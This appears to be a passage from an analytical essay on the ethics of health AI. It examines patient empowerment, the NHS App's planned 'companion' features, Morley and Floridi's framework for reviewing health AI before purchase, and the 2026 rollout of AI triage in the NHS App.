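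Kapeller and Loosman suggest that apps could explain what a result means and list nearby clinicians, including ones who understand the stigma of some conditions. They also suggest that clinicians could learn how to respond to patients who arrive with a result, and that users could help to design the apps. Most of these remedies would fit easily into a specification for a digital companion. Involving users in design goes further than anything Morley and Floridi discuss in detail, because it gives patients a say in what the app is for as well as in how much they decide while using it. Kapeller and Loosman did not study users' experiences, and they leave open the possibility that empowerment is the wrong aim for these apps, so their position is close to Morley and Floridi's.

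Nickel and colleagues consider a more radical fix, redefining health empowerment as improving the health literacy and access of the people who have the least of both. Under this definition, an app that helped only well-off, well-informed people would not be empowering. They decide against it for three reasons. Justice is ambiguous, since a cheap app might help the worst off and widen inequality at the same time. The definition would also contradict the experience of the Quantified Self movement, whose mostly well-resourced members track their bodies and feel empowered by it. And it would ignore autonomy, which is worth increasing even in people who already have a lot of it.

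They settle for interpreting the existing word "empowerment" through values such as justice and autonomy. On their view, a tool can truthfully be called empowering if it promotes either value on some reasonable understanding of it. They also doubt that the five requirements in *Mobile health technology and empowerment* are helpful, because little in digital health would meet them. But their own standard is too easy to meet. A company could satisfy it with an app that makes keen runners slightly better informed, and go on using the word much as before.

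Still, Nickel and colleagues ask who benefits, a question that the criteria for a companion leave out. They can describe the exercise programmes in Western and colleagues' review, which helped mainly better-off people, as empowering for the individuals but unjust for the community. Perfectly flexible companions could produce the same result without breaking any of Morley and Floridi's rules.

One of their proposals would make use of the inequality. If confident patients managed their chronic conditions with digital tools, a GP practice might free a morning for people it rarely reaches. Nickel and colleagues point out that these confident patients, given more data, may ask for more appointments, and that they know how to get them. Studies have not consistently shown that digital tools free resources.

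It is also unclear whether empowerment ever required patients to take charge. Cao and colleagues use a framework in which control includes deciding how engaged to be in one's own care. By that standard, a patient who knowingly leaves a decision to her surgeon is empowered. Morley and Floridi's objection then applies to the version of empowerment in NHS policy, and a better version could include most of what they want from a digital companion.

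### "My Companion" and the "doctor in your pocket"

The NHS has since adopted the word "companion" while still using "empowerment". The government's 10 Year Health Plan, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future* (2025), went to Parliament in July 2025. It promises to make the NHS App a "world-leading tool for patient access, empowerment and care planning", according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App* (2026). The app's planned features include My Companion, where people would upload health data, and My Care, where they would manage long-term conditions.

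Wes Streeting, then the health secretary, said in a UK government press release that the NHS App would become a "doctor in your pocket". The government expects automated information, digital advice, direct input from specialists and follow-ups at the patient's request to replace two-thirds of outpatient appointments. Clow and Hope (2026), in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, an NHS England blog post, describe a more modest companion that is "not a doctor or nurse" and does not treat symptoms, but connects the information it holds about a person with the services the NHS can offer. This is nearer to Morley and Floridi's meaning, but Clow and Hope do not mention them, and the phrase "digital companion" was in use years before Morley and Floridi's paper.

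Clow and Hope illustrate the idea with an early prototype and an invented user. Alex is 39, gave up smoking six months ago, has just learned that he has type 2 diabetes and has had a cough for four weeks. The app already holds essential facts about him. It asks him some questions, refers him for tests and prompts him to book an appointment. It helps him monitor his symptoms and sends "the appropriate data" to his GP and hospital. It also invites him to classes on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, although nobody in the story has diagnosed him with it.

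Sending the data to everyone involved nearly meets the requirement that patient and clinician have the same relevant information. As for the other criteria, Clow and Hope mention no record of how much Alex wants to decide for himself, no way for him to hand the decision to a doctor (although clinicians will review the AI-assisted triage), and no explanation of why the app suggested those classes. Their short blog post may leave out some of what the designers have in mind, but the aims it states include "putting patients in control" and reducing demand on the NHS, which were also the aims of Empower the Person. IBM, a contractor on the app, describes the next phase as a "health companion" and writes that the app "empowers patients".

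The features NHS England has delivered are more ordinary, and many extend services that Hunt promised in 2017. The roadmap that Full Fact checked in February 2026 listed wider prescription tracking, a new version of the GP record, and 102 acute hospital trusts whose patients could change or cancel appointments in the app. It named none of the "My" features. HTN (2026), a health technology news site, reported more than 39 million app users and 62.3 million logins in November 2025. Global Government Forum's *NHS App Roadmap highlights latest pilots, priorities and plans* (2026) says NHS England also plans to help people understand their test results, which would go some way towards turning information into knowledge in Kapeller and Loosman's sense.

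My Companion does not appear to have launched by late 2026. A UK government timetable sets December 2028 as the date for the single patient record, which would bring a person's medical records together in the app.

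## Ethical review of health AI before it is bought and used

Morley and Floridi propose an ethical review before a health service signs a contract for a tool, when it has the most freedom to change or refuse it. The review would cover products such as triage software, which sorts patients by urgency and directs them to a service. The NHS was piloting this kind of software in its app by March 2026, so the proposal can now be tried on a real case.

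### What the law leaves open

In their 2019 preprint on the NHS AI Lab, Morley and Floridi accept that health AI needs strict regulation to keep patients safe. But regulations only limit what people may do. A health service still has to choose among the lawful options, and some are much better than others. Morley and Floridi compare regulations to the rules of a game, which every player must follow but which are not a strategy for winning.

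Soft ethics deals with the choices that the law leaves open. Floridi contrasts it with hard ethics, the moral reasoning that goes into making or changing the law. For example, a regulator's approval of an accurate cancer-detection tool allows a hospital to buy it, but soft ethics is needed to decide whether the hospital should do so if it has too few specialists to treat the extra patients.

This division of labour assumes that the law already sets adequate limits, which many people in British health care doubt. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, 73% of respondents to a national commission on regulating health AI disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. These are opinions, and do not show that unsafe tools are on sale. If the respondents are right,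 though, the law on health AI needs to be improved before soft ethics can build on it.

### Six concerns about algorithms

The framework combines six concerns, the levels at which to look for them, and the stages of an algorithm's life cycle. Morley and Floridi took the concerns from a 2016 paper mapping the ethics of algorithms, which Floridi wrote with Brent Mittelstadt and others.

| Concern | What can go wrong | Example |
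|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | The software produces a probability, which rarely establishes a cause | A smartwatch reports an irregular heartbeat because it reads the pulse badly through the wearer's skin colour |
| Inscrutable evidence | Clinicians and patients cannot see which data led to a recommendation | A hospital system recommends the wrong dose because of a bug that nobody can see |
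| Misguided evidence | The conclusions are only as reliable and neutral as the data | Watson for Oncology, a cancer system trained mainly on Western data, does worse for Chinese patients |
| Unfair outcomes | One group gains or loses more than another | Software that favours patients with better predicted outcomes puts Black and minority ethnic patients at a disadvantage |
| Transformative effects | Profiling changes how people understand their situation | A health app turns data it collects in the background into advice that the user cannot easily challenge |
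| Traceability | People struggle to find the cause of a harm or who is responsible | A patient comes to harm after software advises a clinician, and nobody knows who is liable |

One fault can raise several of these concerns. If a smartwatch maker tests its product mostly on light-skinned people, for example, the evidence is misguided and the outcome is unfair. The list is therefore more useful for prompting reviewers than for counting risks. Poor traceability is also relevant to the argument about health apps, because it makes it easier to blame patients for software mistakes.

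### AI triage at five levels

A level of abstraction is the perspective from which someone examines a system. For example, a buyer, an architect and a plumber can notice different things about the same house. Morley and Floridi use five levels to examine health AI, and illustrate them with a triage system trained on poor data.

Suppose a woman with nausea and back pain describes her symptoms to the system. At the individual level, the system may misjudge how ill she is. Morley and Floridi write that these can be symptoms of a heart attack in women but typically are not in men, so a system trained mostly on men's data may advise her to stay at home. At the interpersonal level, her GP may disagree with the advice. If she trusts the system more than the GP, she may ignore a warning that could save her life, and her relationship with the GP may suffer.

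At the group level, the same system may be less accurate for any group the data represent poorly. Morley and Floridi note that about 80% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which look for links between genes and disease, are of European descent. They say most medical datasets have the same problem. However, the figure is weak evidence about triage, because a triage system mainly uses symptoms and facts such as age and sex. Someone would have to compare this system's error rates for Black and white patients to find out whether it is worse for Black patients.

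At the institutional level, the health service may not be able to investigate. One organisation may have collected the data, another combined them and a third analysed them, and some of these organisations may have no duty to tell the health service what they did. A hospital that learns of the woman's case may therefore be unable to find the cause, protect the next patient or keep the public's trust.

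At the societal level, policymakers may use the system's output to decide where to spend money. If the system often misses heart disease in one town, the town will look healthier than it is and may get fewer cardiologists. Residents who cannot audit the algorithm will find it hard to show that they need more.

All five problems can come from the same poor data, but the levels matter because different people can detect and correct the problem at each one. The woman cannot tell from her own case whether the system fails women in general, and her GP cannot tell whether it has distorted a regional budget. Morley and Floridi complain that the NHS code of conduct asked developers to think about their specific user but gave commissioners, the staff who buy services, no guidance on assessing effects on groups.

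### When an accurate tool does harm

The third part of the framework follows an algorithm from the business case through design, obtaining data, building and testing to use. Morley and Floridi argue that decisions at any stage can make an algorithm's effects better or worse, so good intentions in the business case can disappear by the time staff use the product. They make this point in reply to the phrase "rubbish in, rubbish out", which people often use to explain unfair algorithms.

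Their example is an algorithm that finds breast cancer in mammograms more accurately than before. Its makers obtained the data ethically, and the data represent the population well, but the health system cannot cope with the extra patients. If a hospital diagnoses and treats 100 people a month, and the algorithm raises diagnoses to 120 without any change in staffing, then after six months 120 people will know that they may have cancer and still be waiting for treatment.

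Morley and Floridi classify this as a transformative effect at the individual and institutional levels, because the anxiety of waiting without help reduces patients' autonomy. Testing the algorithm's accuracy would reveal neither this loss of autonomy nor the more obvious harm of delay.

The hospital may still be right to use the algorithm, because some of the extra patients might otherwise have learned of their cancer later, when it was harder to treat. It could hire more staff beforehand, introduce the algorithm gradually or treat the most urgent cases first. An ethical review would help if it made the hospital consider these options before the queue formed. The same problem would arise with any better screening test, so this part of the framework is not specific to AI.

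A single review before purchase cannot cover every stage. A hospital may lose two surgeons the following year, or the supplier may change the software. Morley and Floridi emphasize the whole life of an algorithm, which is a reason to repeat the review after purchase.

### From an ethics board to an international guideline

In 2019, Morley and Floridi wanted the NHS AI Lab to have an ethics advisory board that included at least ethicists, policymakers, clinicians, patients, developers, academics, regulators and information management specialists. They thought a new body was necessary because existing research review boards were struggling to evaluate increasingly technical proposals. They also warned the Lab not to repeat care.data, an NHS programme for collecting GP records that failed after a public backlash.

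By January 2020 the proposal had become international. In the question-and-answer page on the Oxford Internet Institute website, Morley says that an advisory committee of technologists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers, human rights experts and patient representatives should write a guideline for ethical review. The committee would follow the best practice of the Guideline International Network, whose member organisations produce clinical guidelines, so that the guideline could go into the network's library for health systems to adopt. Morley also proposes a mechanism for reviewing the analysis regularly.

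The change from a board to a guideline removes members who can question a developer and respond to an unusual case. A guideline depends on the people who apply it, but it could reach far more health systems, many of which could not assemble such a board themselves. Neither version specifies what score or finding would stop a purchase.

### What the literature review supports

Much of the support for the framework comes from *The ethics of AI in health care*, a literature survey by Morley, Machado and colleagues (2020). They searched five databases to find out how to categorise the main ethical risks of health AI and what policymakers, regulators and developers should consider. According to a preprint version, *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care*, they began with the 2016 map, looked for medical examples of each of its six concerns, and then asked how the problems differed between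 levels.

This shows that all six concerns arise in medicine, but not that the list is complete, because the researchers began and ended with the same categories. The number of levels is also a matter of judgement. The preprint uses six, with a "sectoral" level between the institutional and the societal.

The survey's best argument for reviewing each purchase is that the evidence for health AI is often limited. Morley and colleagues report that many studies use small samples, and that the systems rarely work in settings different from the one where researchers first tested them. A hospital in Leeds therefore cannot assume that a product will perform as it did in Boston. A faulty algorithm could also give the same wrong diagnosis to thousands of patients, whereas a doctor may misdiagnose one and then learn of the error. Each health system would have to carry out its own review, even if an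 international guideline standardised the questions.

Morley and colleagues left out problems that affect all digital health, including privacy, consent, patient safety, evidence that a product works, and unequal access to technology. This was a sensible way to isolate the problems specific to AI. But a buyer cares about every serious problem, whether or not AI causes it, and would need to add these to the six concerns.

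In their updated survey, *The Ethics of AI in Health Care*, Morley and Floridi (2024) describe AI's impact on health care as undeniable, but say it is less clear whether that impact will be ethically justifiable.

### Guidance since 2020

Morley had urged the World Health Organization (WHO), which was already preparing ethical guidance, to follow her and Floridi's approach. In June 2021 WHO published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which sets out six principles, including protecting people's autonomy and ensuring that someone is accountable. In January 2024 it added guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. WHO recommended that governments have a regulator assess and approve such models for health care, and require independent audits once organisations use them on a large scale. Morley and Floridi also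 want products checked both before and after they come into use, but WHO can only advise and cannot stop a hospital from buying a product.

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, published an algorithmic impact assessment it had worked on with the NHS AI Lab. Under it, developers who wanted data from a planned national collection of medical images would first have to consider the possible harms of their project, with patients and the public taking part. This is the kind of required check Morley and Floridi wanted, but it applies at an early stage of development and would not cover a hospital's purchase of a finished product.

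Morley and Floridi's own proposals have since grown beyond the review of individual products. Morley, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Global Health in the Age of AI*, drew on a symposium that the Cini Foundation in Venice held with Yale's Digital Ethics Center. They list five things a health system needs for ethical AI:

- robust exchange of data
- reliable knowledge, with autonomy for staff
- active protection of the values of health care
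- validated outcomes, with meaningful accountability
- environmental sustainability

A hospital cannot supply most of the items on this list by filling in a form before a purchase, which suggests that a good review depends on a capable institution. *Global Health in the Age of AI* (2026), a volume in the Cini Foundation's book series, takes its title from the symposium.

### The NHS App's triage tool as a test

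In July 2026 NHS England announced that it would speed up the introduction of AI triage in the NHS App. *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* gives a target of more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028. Patients answer questions about their problem, and the tool adapts later questions to their answers. The tool then directs them to a service, such as a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department, or gives clinicians information to help them prioritise. In the pilot that HTN describes, a clinician reviewed the tool's summary before anyone contacted the patient with the next steps.

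NHS England's main reported result comes from a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady. This could benefit even people who never open the app, since they would get through sooner. But as Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out, NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand merely moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. A shorter phone queue also does not show how often the tool sent patients to the wrong place.

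Morley and Floridi's levels help identify what a buyer would still want to know. For individual patients, the main question is accuracy. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, cite accuracy of roughly 48% to 90% for digital symptom checkers. That range covers other products, so it doesn't establish how accurate this one is, and a clinician may catch its mistakes. Shaw and colleagues also note that nobody has adequately compared the errors of AI triage with those of human triage. Without that comparison, even a precise error rate would not show whether AI triage left patients better or worse off.

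The tool might save clinicians time or cause arguments with patients. The GP who led the pilot said that the tool had not replaced doctors' judgement and had given them time to exercise that judgement. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, has warned that GPs increasingly begin consultations by correcting information their patients got from AI, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. He was talking about AI in general, and the pilot might avoid the problem because a clinician sees the summary first.

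The differences between groups are more troubling. In a survey by the Health Foundation, a health charity and think tank, 49% of respondents said they would use the feature. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports that in households where the main earner was in casual work or unemployed, 35% were willing to use it and 36% were not. People may act differently when they are ill than they said they would in a survey, and NHS England has promised to keep other ways of contacting a GP. Whether poorer patients lose out will depend on how well practices staff those other routes once most requests arrive through the app.

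At the institutional level, Shaw and colleagues report that health-care organisations currently carry the liability for clinical decisions in general. It is unclear how providers, developers and regulators would share responsibility if software made triage decisions without a person involved. The societal level has received the least attention, although a tool available to every app user in England could produce a national picture of demand that includes the tool's own errors.

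Outside opinion of the plan is divided. The King's Fund's *Our response to the government's announcement of investment in NHS technology* welcomes the wider £10 billion programme because it could speed up improvements in care. The Health Foundation's Tim Horton told Pulse that the NHS lacks a long-term strategy for AI and risks adopting it piecemeal. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS* contrasts the programme with new medicines, which need regulatory approval and an assessment of their value before the NHS pays for them.

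NHS England does not appear to have published an ethical assessment of the tool. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Equalities impact assessment*, updated in March 2026, covers the whole 10 Year Health Plan and addresses a legal duty under the Equality Act. Morley and Floridi regard such legal compliance as the starting point. NHS England may have done a fuller assessment internally, but patients and outside experts could not check it.

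The most thorough independent work is the evaluation by Shaw and colleagues, which should finish by the end of January 2027. It covers AI triage at patients' first contact with the NHS, including the risks of putting it in the app. The May 2026 version of their protocol lists Morley in the advisory group. By July the team had added a question about what kind of monitoring could help the NHS decide whether to adopt, keep or drop such tools.

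The evaluation will therefore arrive after the first expansion has begun but more than a year before the deadline for all users. This timing does not meet Morley and Floridi's standard of assessment before purchase. The evaluation could still influence most of the expansion if NHS England is willing to change or delay its plans. Shaw and colleagues can make recommendations but cannot enforce them.

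### Unequal health care and the limits of review

McLennan, Lee and colleagues argue in *AI ethics is not a panacea* that even a rigorous review might not address the most serious injustice. They are replying to a different framework, by Danton Char and colleagues, which also follows health AI through the stages of its development. They discuss a commercial US algorithm that used patients' past costs to predict who needed extra care. Its designers had left out race to avoid bias. But Black patients incurred about $1,800 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

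A good review could have caught this, because cost is a poor measure of need. McLennan and colleagues therefore ask what would have happened if the designers had predicted the risk of death instead. Studies have found higher death rates from critical illness in American hospitals that serve mostly minority patients, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. An algorithm could predict those deaths accurately and still reproduce the effects of unequal care. McLennan and colleagues call Char's framework a step forward but conclude that "frameworks are never enough" without action on the inequalities themselves. The Council of Europe also traces much of the bias in medical AI to bias and inequality in society.

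Morley and Floridi would probably accept most of this. Their mammography example places the harm in an overstretched health system, and at their societal level, reviewers consider how care is distributed. In a 2025 article, Morley and colleagues, including A. Fiske, one of McLennan's co-authors, state that technology alone cannot resolve fundamental inequities in health care. The remaining disagreement is about how much to expect from a review. A review can show that a product would make an unfair service worse, and the hospital can then refuse the product, but patients would still have the unfair service.

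### Who would enforce the guideline

Morley and Floridi want all AI to be assessed before it enters a health system, but they do not say who would stop a hospital that skipped the assessment. McLennan and colleagues doubt that the many existing guidelines have had any effect on the ethics of AI in practice. A hospital under pressure could choose a supplier first and complete the assessment afterwards, making it the "mere formality" that Morley and Floridi warn against.

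Their writings suggest two replies. The first is that the guideline would work alongside the law, so regulators would still deal with unsafe products. The second is that paying attention to ethics is in the health system's own interest. Morley and colleagues argue, using care.data as a cautionary example, that ethical mistakes can lead the public to reject a technology and legislators to restrict it badly, so a health service that neglects ethics may lose the benefits it hoped for.

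The second reply is weaker when the need is urgent. Liz Clow, NHS England's director of digital products, told Pulse in March 2026 that "the money isn't there" to meet demand for GPs in the old ways. She also said that the first pilots were in practices already buying AI triage. A possible loss of public trust in a few years is a distant threat to a practice whose phones are jammed every morning.

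Parliament could make ethical assessment compulsory, but it would then be a legal requirement, and soft ethics would cover only what goes beyond it. NHS England could take the less drastic step of refusing to fund any AI product without a published assessment and requiring suppliers to provide the data for a repeat assessment each year. That would give the guideline some force without new legislation, but NHS England would then be judging products that it is eager to introduce.
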